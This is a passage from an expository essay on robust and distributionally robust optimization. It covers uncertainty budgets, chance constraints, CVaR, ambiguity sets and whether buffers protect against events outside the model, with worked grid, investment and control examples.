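The software chooses the prices along with the plan. It doesn't have to minimize them separately, because the plan is safe if it finds any prices that satisfy the inequality. Replacing |*x*ⱼ| with *y*ⱼ, as before, makes the whole problem linear. Each uncertain constraint adds one price for the budget and one for each uncertain coefficient, so large problems remain practical to solve.

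### How the plan survives outside its own set

A budget of Γ guarantees that the plan holds if no more than Γ coefficients go wrong. Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the probability of violation when any number of them may go wrong. They assumed that the errors are independent, that each is symmetric (equally likely to be high or low by a given amount), and that none exceeds its stated maximum. Under these assumptions, the probability that the plan violates the constraint is at most

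exp(−Γ²/2*n*).

They also proved a tighter bound based on the binomial distribution. With ν = (Γ + *n*)/2, and μ for the fractional part of ν, it is

2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ)·C(*n*, ⌊ν⌋) + C(*n*, ⌊ν⌋ + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* and ⌊ν⌋ is ν rounded down. When ν is a whole number, this is the probability of getting at least ν heads in *n* fair coin tosses. For 200 coefficients and Γ = 34, that means 117 heads or more, which happens just under 1% of the time. The exponential bound gives about 5.6% for the same budget.

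The larger the number of uncertain terms, the smaller the share that the planner has to protect against. The binomial bound gives these budgets:

| Uncertain terms | Γ for a violation bound of about 1% or less | Share of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With five terms, partial protection can't give a 1% guarantee. If each error is always at one of its two extremes, all five are harmful together about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

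The set for 200 terms contains almost none of what might happen, rather than about 99% of it. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the harmful errors add up to about 50 full-sized ones on average, well above the budget of 33.9. The plan usually still works because favorable errors cancel most of the harmful ones. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet likewise note that the probability of leaving the set is only a loose upper limit on the probability of violation. With uniform errors, the true probability of violation for the 200 terms is below 2 in 100,000. So a robust plan can give a great deal of protection outside its uncertainty set, provided that the errors are independent.

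### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value robustness gives up in a knapsack problem. A planner chooses from 200 items, each with a value and a weight, to maximize total value within a weight limit. Each weight may be off by up to 10%. The nominal selection is worth 5,592. Full protection reduces this by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduces it by only 1.54% and keeps the probability of exceeding the weight limit to at most 0.57%.

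Full protection is the same as making every item 10% heavier, which shrinks the usable capacity by about 9%. The value falls by less than that because the planner can drop the items worth least for their weight. The smaller budget reduces the value less because it relies on many errors cancelling each other out.

Neither source of savings is guaranteed, as PILOT4 shows. Bertsimas and Sim allowed its uncertain coefficients to be wrong by up to 2%, and full protection then worsened the objective by 7.11%. Partial protection worsened it almost as much unless the planner accepted a high probability of violation. They attributed this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. The constraint that Ben-Tal and colleagues examined has 27, and Γ must be about 13 for the binomial bound to fall below 1%. But only seven of the 27 multiply decisions that are nonzero in the nominal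 plan, so for that plan a Γ of 13 is the same as full protection.

The 7.11% loss is also consistent with Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's finding that protection worsened the objective by less than 1%, because they assumed errors of 0.1%, a twentieth of the size. A reported loss means little unless the size of the uncertainty set is also given.

The price of robustness varies widely in recent applications. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) designed a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The load on the column, the mixture fed into it and a physical property of that mixture were uncertain. The cheapest robust column needed 14% more capital than the cheapest nominal one if the operators could adjust the heating and the flow after learning the conditions, and 49% more if they had to fix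 these settings in advance. Much of the 49% came from Ben-Tal and colleagues' first assumption, that the planner makes every decision before seeing the data. For more expensive columns, the adjustable design cost no more to run under expected conditions than a nominal column with the same capital cost, so its price of robustness was zero.

The nominal columns had little room for error. Schwientek and colleagues tried to adjust five of them to each of 28 possible conditions. Depending on the column, no adjustment could satisfy the constraints in 7 to 15 of those conditions.

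The loss in nominal performance from protection also depends on the network. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, a 2026 tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, points out that the loss is small if a vulnerable route has a good alternative and large if the only alternative is a long detour. In *A Cost-Optimization Model for EV Charging Stations Utilizing Solar Energy* (2025), raising Γ from 0 to 30 increased the nominal cost by 4.64% and reduced the worst cost within the uncertainty set by about 14%.

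Protection sometimes reduces performance very little. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a supporting arm made of thin bars to be as rigid as possible under one main load. By their measure, a stray load 1% as strong bent this arm 17 times as much as the main load did. A robust arm, designed for stray loads up to 10% as strong as the main one, was only about 0.2% less rigid under the main load.

These figures compare a robust plan with the nominal plan's predicted result, which the nominal plan may never achieve. The nominal antenna's calculated performance is more than three times as good as the ellipsoidal one's, but nobody could build it accurately enough for it to work. In *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), robust plans cost over 1.1% less than the nominal plan once both had been adjusted to the actual data. They still violated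 a constraint by up to about 40% on average, compared with 42.3% for the nominal plan, so they added little safety.

A robust plan can also cost more than an unprotected one even when prices are bad. Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar (2026), in *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators*, studied a Californian public agency that buys electricity for local customers. They used a budget of uncertainty to protect its plans against expensive imports and low prices for the power it exports. At expected prices, the plan cost $5.2 billion with no protection, $5.5 billion with a budget covering 8% of the uncertain prices, and $5.8 billion with one covering 40%. They then tested the three plans on 157 price paths, most of them simulated. In the worst 5% of cases, the plans cost an average of $5.3 billion, $5.6 billion and $5.8 billion respectively.

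Protection made costs more predictable by narrowing the gap between the planned cost and the cost in bad cases. The test may also have been too mild, since all three plans cost less on average than they would have at expected prices. But in this test, robustness would not have helped a planner who cares about the total cost rather than its predictability.

### When one cause moves every error

The guarantee for 200 terms needs only a small margin because it relies on harmful and favorable errors canceling out, which a common cause can prevent. Suppose again that each of 200 equal terms has an error between −1 and 1, and the plan keeps a margin of Γ = 33.9. If the errors are independent, the probability of violation is below 1%. If instead a single cause, such as the weather, gives all 200 terms the same error, equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, the total error is 200 times that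 number. The plan then fails whenever the common error exceeds 33.9/200, or 0.1695, which has a probability of (1 − 0.1695)/2, or about 41.5%.

This is an unmodeled contingency of kind (b), joint movement. Each coefficient has the same distribution as it would if the errors were independent and uniform, so a planner who checked the coefficients one at a time would find nothing wrong.

A much weaker common cause still breaks the guarantee. Suppose each error is 80% an independent part and 20% a shared part, both uniform between −1 and 1. Any two errors then have a correlation of only about 0.06, which would be easy to miss in a short record. Yet the probability of violation is about 8%, because the shared part alone can raise the total by up to 40.

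Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet prove a bound that allows for dependence, but it is far weaker. For a budget set with *n* uncertain terms, the bound is exp(−Γ²/(2*n*²)), while the earlier one has *n* in place of *n*². For Γ = 33.9 and 200 terms, it guarantees only that the probability of violation is at most 98.6%.

The planner could respond by enlarging the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare this to engineers thickening the bars of a bridge by 30% to 50% to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. But if all the errors move together, the budget has to rise from 33.9 to 196 to reduce the probability of violation to 1%. That is nearly full protection, so using a budget loses almost all its advantage.

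Bertsimas and Sim anticipated the problem and offered a version with common factors. Each coefficient becomes

*a*ⱼ = *ā*ⱼ + *g*₁ⱼη₁ + … + *g*ₖⱼηₖ,

where η₁ to ηₖ are independent sources of uncertainty and *g* measures how strongly each source moves each coefficient. The budget now limits how many sources take their worst values, and the bounds apply to the sources instead of the coefficients. In the example with a 20% shared part, there are 201 sources: the common cause, which can add 40 to the total, and 200 separate ones, which can add 0.8 each. A budget of about 34 covers the common cause and 33 of the others, which calls for a margin of about 66. This restores the 1% guarantee with a third of the margin that full protection would need.

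The planner can do this only after identifying the common cause and estimating its effect on every coefficient. If the planner omits a factor, the remaining sources still look independent, and the software will report a 1% guarantee that doesn't hold.

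## Chance constraints and distributionally robust optimization

A budget of uncertainty limits the probability of failure indirectly, through the number of errors a plan must withstand. A chance constraint limits that probability directly. If *g* is the loss of generation in the two-buffer example and *r* is the reserve, the operator can require

P(*g* ≤ *r*) ≥ 1 − α,

where P stands for probability and α is the failure rate the operator accepts. Suppose *g* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. With α = 1%, the cheapest plan holds 9.9 units of reserve, which covers the loss on 99 days in 100.

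Charnes, Cooper and Symonds arrived at chance constraints by studying heating oil production. A refiner has to decide how much to produce and store before knowing how cold the winter will be. Their paper *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958) models this problem, with several refineries, limited storage and minimum supplies to maintain. In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper presented a general method for plans that unfold over time.

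A plan with several requirements can use either individual or joint chance constraints. An individual chance constraint limits the probability that one requirement fails, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that any of several requirements fails (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022, *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Even if each of 100 power lines has only an independent 1% chance of overloading, there is a 63% chance that at least one overloads.

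For some distributions, a chance constraint leads back to a familiar margin. If the coefficients of a linear constraint have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ, a 1% failure rate requires a margin of

2.33√(σ₁²*x*₁² + … + σₙ²*x*ₙ²).

This has the same form as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoidal margin, but the planner now assumes a distribution for the errors, and the 1% is only as reliable as that assumption.

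### The failures that remain

A chance constraint limits how often a plan fails, but not how badly. Suppose two plans each fail 1% of the time. Plan A costs 101 and loses 10 when it fails, while plan B costs 100 and loses 10,000. Both satisfy a chance constraint with α = 1%, so an optimizer that minimizes cost chooses plan B. This saves 1 unit and raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 100.

Minimizing cost can also make the remaining failures worse. A planner who may leave 1% of outcomes unprotected saves the most by leaving out those that are most expensive to protect against, which are often the most severe.

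Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed this for investors. A portfolio's value-at-risk is the loss it has only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period, so a limit on value-at-risk is a chance constraint. In January 1998, regulators began allowing large banks to use value-at-risk in setting the capital they hold against market losses.

In Basak and Shapiro's model, an investor maximizes expected utility from final wealth and can buy insurance against any outcome at a market price. The constraint requires final wealth to reach a floor with probability 1 − α. The investor's best strategy is to buy enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor in moderately bad outcomes. The investor leaves the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured because insurance against them costs the most.

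In the example Basak and Shapiro use for their charts, the investor starts with wealth of 1 and has to finish with at least 0.9 in 99% of cases. Their formulas imply that an unconstrained investor would finish below 0.9 about 28% of the time. The constraint reduces this to 1%, but in the worst 1% of cases the constrained investor finishes with at most 0.40, compared with at most 0.45 for the unconstrained one.

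These investors do care about the size of their losses, since their utility falls as wealth falls. They still lose more in the worst cases because paying for insurance against moderate losses leaves them with less wealth in all other outcomes. Basak and Shapiro prove that expected losses in the worst outcomes are at least as large as without the constraint, under a standard family of preferences and with a constant interest rate and price of risk.

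Results from other models are more mixed. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem eases if prices can jump suddenly, because the investor then moves closer to insuring against everything. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg modeled the whole market and found that investors who manage value-at-risk tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intended, but sometimes raise the probability of extreme losses.

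### Measuring the size of the failures

Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected loss instead of the probability of a loss. In their model, investors under this limit have more wealth in the worst outcomes than unconstrained investors do.

A closely related measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, recommend it because value-at-risk doesn't measure how far losses exceed the threshold. At α = 1%, plan A has a CVaR of 10 and plan B one of 10,000, so requiring a CVaR of at most 100 rules out plan B.

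CVaR is also convenient to compute. For a random loss *L*, it equals the smallest value, over all numbers *t*, of

*t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)]/α,

where E stands for the expected value. The software can choose *t* along with the plan, much as it chooses the prices in Bertsimas and Sim's method. If there is a finite list of scenarios and the losses are linear in the decisions, the problem remains a linear program.

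But the planner still needs to know the distribution, particularly its tail, where data are scarcest. Suppose a plan loses 10 on 0.9% of days and 10,000 on 0.1% of days. Its CVaR at 1% is 1,009. A record of 500 independent days has a 61% chance of containing no 10,000 loss. A planner who relies on such a record will calculate a CVaR of at most 10.

CVaR is also the highest expected loss an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Kuhn and colleagues explain that coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, can be written as worst-case expectations over a set of distributions. A planner who limits CVaR is therefore already doing a form of distributionally robust optimization.

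### The best plan under the worst distribution

In general, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) solves

min over plans *x* of [ max over distributions P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)] ].

Here *Z* lists the uncertain quantities, ℓ(*x*, *Z*) is the loss from plan *x* given their values, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. The opponent sees the plan and then chooses the distribution in 𝒫 with the highest expected loss. The planner can treat constraints the same way, for example by requiring that the probability of failure stay below 1% under every distribution in 𝒫.

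Kuhn and colleagues relate this caution to a thought experiment by Ellsberg, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with unknown proportions. The caution also makes statistical sense, because a plan that looks best on past data tends to do worse on new data (the optimizer's curse), and assuming a bad distribution offsets some of this optimism.

The planner's protection depends on what the opponent may do. Suppose the operator has records for 100 days, with no generation lost on 90 days, 4 units lost on each of nine days, and 8 units lost on one day. Each unit of reserve costs 1 per day, and each unit of lost generation beyond the reserve causes damage worth 20.

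An operator who treats the record as the true distribution should buy another unit of reserve if the probability of needing it exceeds 1 in 20. Losses exceeded 0 on 10% of days and 4 on 1%, so the best plan holds 4 units, at an expected cost of 4 + 20 × 0.01 × 4 = 4.8. This approach, called sample average approximation, gives the unprotected plan for comparison.

### Fixed moments

The oldest ambiguity sets, including the one in Scarf's newsvendor problem, contain every distribution with given moments, such as the mean and variance. The worst-case distribution can then include outcomes that have never occurred, as long as its moments match. If *Z* can't be negative and only its mean μ is known, the probability that *Z* is at least τ can be as high as μ/τ (for τ above μ). If the standard deviation is known too, the probability that *Z* is at least *k* standard deviations from the mean can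 be as high as 1/*k*².

These bounds allow for much more extreme outcomes than a normal distribution does. An outcome can have a 1% probability of falling at least 10 standard deviations from the mean in either direction, whereas under a normal distribution the distance with that probability is about 2.6 standard deviations.

The losses in the operator's record have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of about 1.37. An opponent who has to match only the mean can give a loss of 20 units a probability of 2.2%. Matching the standard deviation as well reduces this to 0.49%. For reserves above about 2.4, the highest expected shortfall is

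½[√(σ² + (*r* − μ)²) − (*r* − μ)].

Adding the cost of reserve and minimizing the total gives *r* ≈ 3.28, so the distributionally robust plan holds less reserve than the unprotected one.

This happens because the opponent's distribution differs considerably from the record. Against a reserve of 3.28, the worst distribution has a loss of about 6.4 with probability 5% and a loss of about 0.1 otherwise. When the probability of the large loss is exactly 5%, adding reserve no longer lowers the expected cost. The robust plan has a worst-case expected cost of 6.43, compared with 6.56 for the unprotected plan. If the record is accurate, though, the robust plan's expected cost is about 5.52 instead of 4.8, because its reserve doesn't quite cover the 4-unit losses.

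Kuhn and colleagues note that distributions with the same moments can have very different shapes, so a moment set always contains some distributions that ample data would rule out. The moments are also estimates, so Delage and Ye let the mean and covariance vary around their estimated values by enough that the set includes the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence.

In some problems, requiring every distribution in the set to have the same mean removes all the protection. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, point out that if the loss is linear in the uncertain data, the expected loss depends only on the data's mean. Every distribution in the set then gives the same expected loss, so the robust plan is the same as the nominal one.

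Moment sets include some distributions in which errors move together. If the errors are independent and uniform, the earlier constraint with 200 equal terms and a margin of 33.9 is violated with a probability below 2 in 100,000. A planner who assumes only that the errors are uncorrelated, with the same means and variances, has to allow for a probability of up to 5.5%, because uncorrelated errors can still be large on the same days. If a common cause correlates the errors, the true distribution is outside this set.

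### Divergence balls

Instead of fixing moments, a planner can start from a reference distribution and include every distribution close to it. One measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If outcome *i* has probability *q*ᵢ under the reference distribution and *p*ᵢ under another, the divergence is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *p*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/*q*ₙ).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if any outcome has *q*ᵢ = 0 and *p*ᵢ > 0. The opponent can therefore make recorded outcomes more or less likely, but can't put any probability on an outcome that has zero probability in the reference distribution.

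In the operator's example, a ball of radius 0.05 around the record lets the opponent raise the probability of an 8-unit loss from 1% to about 5.5%. This exceeds the 5% threshold, so the robust plan holds 8 units, twice as many as the unprotected plan. A larger radius never raises the reserve above 8, because the opponent cannot produce a loss above 8.

This limit depends on the reference distribution. If the operator fits a smooth curve that gives some probability to every size of loss, the opponent can make very large losses more likely too. But the protection then depends on how the operator extended the curve beyond the data.

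For a single chance constraint, a Kullback-Leibler ball only changes the required probability. In the example, a radius of 0.05 can raise the failure rate from 1% to 5.5%. Keeping the failure rate at or below 5.5% for every distribution in the ball is therefore the same as keeping it at or below 1% under the reference distribution.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, also object that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the record never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. Every distribution in the ball puts all of its probability on values in the record, whereas a continuous distribution gives those values probability zero. However, Kuhn and colleagues cite results showing that, for large samples, the worst expected loss over a suitable divergence ball can still be a reliable upper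 bound on the true expected loss.

Some divergences, such as total variation, don't have this restriction. With total variation, the opponent can move a fixed share of the probability, say 2%, anywhere in the outcome space. The size of that share doesn't depend on how far the probability moves, so if losses can grow without limit, the worst expected loss is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues note that researchers often use a restricted version, which again confines the opponent to outcomes possible under the reference distribution.

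### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are. A distribution is like a set of sand piles, each at the position of an outcome. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution the opponent can reach with at most ε of work.

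The opponent can therefore create outcomes that have never occurred, but distant ones use up more of the budget. At a distance *d* from every recorded outcome, the opponent can place a probability of at most ε/*d*. Some versions charge for the *p*-th power of the distance, and a total budget of ε then allows at most ε/*d*ᵖ. (Many papers define the radius as the *p*-th root of that budget, which makes the limit (ε/*d*)ᵖ.)

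Suppose the radius is 0.1 in the operator's example. The shortest move that creates a loss of 20 starts from the day with a loss of 8, which is 12 units away. The opponent can therefore give a loss of 20 a probability of at most 0.1/12, or 0.83%. Small surprises use much less of the radius, since moving the whole 1% from a loss of 8 to a loss of 8.1 uses only 0.001 of the 0.1 allowed.

The table compares the plans. The last row uses a larger radius and assumes that no loss can exceed 20.

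| Ambiguity set | Highest probability of a 20-unit loss | Reserve chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 0 | 4 |
| Same mean and standard deviation | 0.49% | 3.28 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, radius 0.05 | 0 | 8 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1 | 0.83% | 4 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 1, losses up to 20 | 6.5% | 20 |

An ambiguity set can contain an event without making the plan better prepared for it. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 includes much larger losses but leaves the reserve unchanged, while the Kullback-Leibler ball doubles the reserve without including any new loss sizes.

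### When the protected plan is the unprotected one

If losses have no upper limit, the operator should hold 4 units in reserve at every radius, not only at small ones.

A formula from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows why. For a record of *N* outcomes *z*₁ to *z*_N, the worst expected loss over the ball is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λε + (1/*N*) × [the sum over *i* of max over *z* of (ℓ(*z*) − λ|*z* − *z*ᵢ|)].

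This holds if the outcome space is closed and convex and the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, as it is here. λ acts as a penalty per unit of distance. Damage in the example rises by at most 20 for each extra unit of lost generation. If λ is below 20, the opponent can gain without limit by moving an outcome farther away. If λ is 20 or more, the opponent gains nothing by moving an outcome. The minimum is therefore at λ = 20, and the worst expected damage is the average damage in the record plus 20ε.

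The extra 20ε raises the reported cost of every plan equally, whatever its reserve, so it doesn't affect which plan is cheapest. The opponent's best strategy is to give a tiny probability to an enormous loss, against which a few more units of reserve make almost no difference.

DRO with a Wasserstein ball returns the sample average plan if the transport cost is proportional to distance, the steepest slope of the loss is the same for every plan, and the outcome space is large enough for the loss to keep rising at that slope. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If no loss can exceed 20, the third condition fails, but the best reserve is still 4 units at any radius below 0.76. Above that radius, it jumps to 20.

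Whether the slope varies between plans can depend on how the planner measures distance. Suppose an investor divides a fixed sum among several assets, without borrowing, and wants the highest expected return. If distance is the largest change in any one return, the worst case is an equal drop in every return. This hurts all portfolios equally, so the investor chooses the same portfolio as without protection. If distance is instead the sum of the changes, the worst case puts the whole drop on the largest holding, which gives the investor a reason to diversify. Bomze and colleagues prove more generally that the means of the distributions in a Wasserstein ball form a ball around the reference mean, so a problem that is linear in the uncertain data becomes ordinary robust optimization over that ball.

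### A guarantee from a finite record

Wasserstein balls are attractive because they provide a guarantee from limited data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, such as 95%. When it does, the plan's true expected loss can't exceed the worst expected loss over the ball, so the planner can report that worst case as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

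For long records, the required radius is

ε = [ln(*c*₁/β)/(*c*₂*N*)]^(1/max(*m*, 2)),

where *m* is the number of uncertain quantities and the constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on *m* and on the distribution's tail. (The case *m* = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula.) With one uncertain quantity, the planner needs four times as much data to halve the radius. With ten, halving it takes 1,024 times as much. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves consider this radius too conservative for practical use, and they advise planners to choose a smaller one by testing plans on different parts of the data.

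The proof assumes that the tail of the distribution falls off at least exponentially fast, which excludes some distributions of rare disasters. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are independent draws from a single distribution, and that future outcomes will come from the same distribution. A record of the Virginia grid from before the growth of data centers would violate the last assumption.

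More data doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. For a single uncertain quantity, extending the record from 100 days to 10,000 shrinks the radius of the ball by a factor of ten. This is appropriate for sampling error, which falls as the record grows. But if a long record describes conditions that no longer hold, the planner gets a small ball around the wrong distribution.

The planner can allow for change by increasing the radius. If the future distribution is within a distance δ of the past one, a ball of radius ε + δ contains it with the same confidence. The record can't determine δ, so the planner has to choose it by judgment, as with the uncertainty set in robust optimization.

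Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee bounds only the expected loss, so it doesn't rule out a disastrous day. It can also apply to a plan with no additional margin. With a radius of 0.1, the operator's worst-case expected cost is 4.8 + 20 × 0.1 = 6.8. The radius needed for 95% confidence may be different, but any radius gives the operator a more cautious cost estimate and the same 4 units of reserve.

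### New ambiguity sets

Several papers from 2026 try to exclude implausible distributions without losing the useful ones. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that an ordinary Wasserstein ball has a single budget for moving probability, which can all be used in one region of the outcome space. They divide the space into regions and give each its own budget for moving probability out of it. In their simulations, this could produce better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball. They don't yet have a formula for setting the budgets to guarantee a given level of confidence, so they calibrate the budgets by computation.

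Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, assume that the distribution belongs to the elliptical family, which includes the normal distribution and others with much heavier tails. Each outcome is a center plus a deviation in some direction, scaled by a random radius. Chen and Xu estimate the center and shape with Bayesian methods and optimize against the worst-case distribution of the radius. In their numerical tests, the method performed substantially better than sample averages and standard DRO.

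Chen and Xu's set covers an important kind of joint movement, in which large deviations coincide. A single radius scales every quantity, so an opponent who makes large radii more likely also makes these joint deviations more likely. However, the protection depends on the true distribution being elliptical, and they also assume independent samples.

Bomze and colleagues let the radius of the ambiguity set depend on the decision. This could suit a planner with good data about some plans and poor data about others, who could then use a larger set for the plans with poor data.

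### The outcome space stays fixed

All these ambiguity sets contain distributions over the same list of variables. Kuhn and colleagues define an ambiguity set as a family of distributions on a common space, which they take to be a fixed closed set 𝒵. Rahimian and Mehrotra likewise define chance constraints, robust optimization and DRO on one given space. The opponent can rearrange probability within that space but can't add a variable.

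In the two-buffer example, suppose the operator's model includes generation losses *g* but not voltage disturbances *h*. The loss function then has no term for a voltage failure, so headroom *v* affects the objective only through its cost. For any ambiguity set, the worst-case cost of a plan with reserve *r* and headroom *v* is

*v* + [the worst-case cost of reserve *r* with no headroom].

The best plan always has *v* = 0. By the earlier margin argument, this holds even if the operator enlarges the ambiguity set to include every possible distribution of *g*.

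The following table shows which of the four kinds of unmodeled contingency each approach can reach.

| Approach | (a) Range | (b) Joint movement | (c) Missing variable | (d) Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint or CVaR with a stated distribution | Only values the distribution allows | Only the dependence it includes | No | No |
| Fixed moments | Yes, within the outcome space | Partly, if covariances are fixed | No | No |
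| Kullback-Leibler ball around data | No | Only combinations already in the record | No | No |
| Wasserstein ball around data | Yes, up to the transport budget | Yes, up to the transport budget | No | No |

A "yes" means the set includes such events, but the plan may still do nothing about them, as the operator's 4 units of reserve show.

Distributionally robust optimization does not protect against wrong responses, because the opponent chooses only the distribution of *Z* and the loss function ℓ stays fixed. If ℓ assumes that each unit of headroom delivers a full unit of relief, the plan will not account for a smaller amount under any distribution of disturbances. A planner who suspects a particular fault can add it to the outcome space as a new variable, and any of these methods can then treat it as an ordinary uncertain quantity with a range. For example, if a unit of headroom might deliver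 as little as 0.8 units of relief, a robust plan for disturbances of up to 5 holds 6.25 units instead of 5.

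## Whether protection carries over to events outside the model

A plan can survive an event that its model leaves out, because a buffer added for one purpose can serve another. It's less clear how much a planner should count on this.

The case for expecting protection to carry over starts from the second condition of the margin argument, that no constraint requires the margin. Robust optimization turns the margin into a constraint, so the optimizer has to keep it however much that worsens the objective. The planner also doesn't need to foresee every event. A grid can lose 7 units of generation to a storm, a fuel shortage or a computer attack, and reserve replaces the power the same way each time. There are far fewer buffers than events, so a planner who lists one severe event for each buffer may be ready for thousands that aren't on the list. Some earlier results support this, such as the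 robust antennas that still worked with errors 20 times as large as those assumed in their design.

The argument against carryover is that a robust optimizer still removes any margin that worsens its objective, unless the uncertainty set requires that margin. A plan that people arrived at through habit contains slack for reasons nobody wrote down, some of which may have been good. Switching to a robust plan removes whatever part of that slack the set doesn't require. People may also be less likely to notice the loss, because the software labels the new plan robust.

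Both arguments are sound, but the first compares the robust plan with the nominal plan, which has no protected margins, while the second compares it with whatever people were doing before they optimized.

### Three plans and three events

Suppose the operator in the two-buffer example includes only generation losses of up to 8 units in the uncertainty set. The robust plan then holds 8 units of reserve and no headroom. The table compares how the three plans perform, listing reserve first and headroom second.

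| Event | Habit (5, 5), cost 10 | Nominal (0, 0), cost 0 | Robust (8, 0), cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed loss of 8 units of generation | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Unlisted event that draws 7 units from reserve | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Unlisted overvoltage that needs 3 units of headroom | Survives | Fails | Fails |

The robust plan protects against one unlisted event but not the other, and the only relevant difference between the events is which buffer they draw on. In each buffer, the cheapest robust plan holds the largest amount that any listed event draws from it. The plan therefore survives an unlisted event exactly when that event draws no more from each buffer than the largest listed draw on that buffer. This carry-over condition does not depend on how strange or unlikely the event is.

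The condition assumes that each buffer works as modeled. If a reserve unit sometimes fails to start, the plan may fail even under the listed events.

In this example the robust plan is never worse than the nominal plan at surviving an event, because it holds at least as much of both buffers. Whether it's better than habit depends on which events hit the grid, and an operator who sees many overvoltages and few large losses would have done better with habit.

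Protection can carry over further when one purchase supplies more than one buffer, but only until someone offers a cheaper way to meet the requirements listed in the model. Suppose every unit of reserve comes from a power station that also supplies 0.4 units of headroom. The 8 units of reserve then bring 3.2 units of headroom, and the robust plan survives the overvoltage. If another supplier offers reserve without headroom at 0.99 per unit instead of 1, the optimizer buys all 8 units there, which saves 0.08 and removes all 3.2 units of headroom.

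### A controller with one good margin

Control engineers debated a very similar case in the 1990s. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) showed by examples that standard robust and optimal design methods can produce controllers that fail when their own coefficients change by vanishingly small amounts.

Their first example has two margins that work like reserve and headroom. The upper gain margin limits how much stronger than modeled the system's response can be before the system becomes unstable, and the lower gain margin limits how much weaker it can be. In this example, maximizing the upper margin, which reached 3.5, left almost no lower margin. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, report that the lower margin was 0.9992, so a response 0.1% weaker than modeled would destabilize the system. The phase margin, which measures how much delay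 the system tolerates, was only 0.17 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. Correcting an inaccuracy in the original calculation improves the lower margin only to 0.9965.

Moreira and Basilio then designed a controller with an objective that covers both gain and phase. It tolerates responses from 0.75 to 1.50 times the modeled strength and has a phase margin of 19 degrees, but the upper margin falls from 3.5 to 1.5. Keel and Bhattacharyya had also tried an arbitrary controller, not designed to maximize the upper margin, which tolerates responses from 0.79 to 1.25. This controller corresponds to habit here. It is much safer than the controller that maximizes the upper margin on the side that the optimization ignored, but less safe than Moreira and Basilio's, which takes both sides into account.

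In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that engineers already knew about this fragility, that the examples were poor, and that a different optimization criterion or implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point. Moreira and Basilio largely take Mäkilä's side and show that the original paper's measure of fragility could be far too pessimistic. For a magnetic suspension system, the measure put the tolerable change in the coefficients at about 10⁻¹³%, but the controller could tolerate 6.58%.

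They seem right that the criterion was at fault rather than robust optimization itself. But designers can choose a better criterion only if they know which margin is missing, and an operator who has never considered overvoltage doesn't know that.

### When a larger budget concentrates the risk

A larger uncertainty set can take protection away in some problems, though it never does in the two-buffer example. Bertsimas and Sim applied their budget of uncertainty to an investor choosing among 150 stocks. Stock 1 has the lowest expected return, about 15%, and can fall short of it by up to 2.4 percentage points. Stock 150 has the highest, 20%, but can fall short by up to 29 points. The investor wants the portfolio with the highest guaranteed return if any Γ of the stocks do as badly as they can.

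With no protection, the investor puts everything into stock 150. As Γ rises, the portfolio spreads out, and for Γ between about 17 and 40 it contains all 150 stocks, with less money in the riskier ones. The largest holding is 4.3%, in stock 1. At Γ = 41, the investor puts everything into stock 1.

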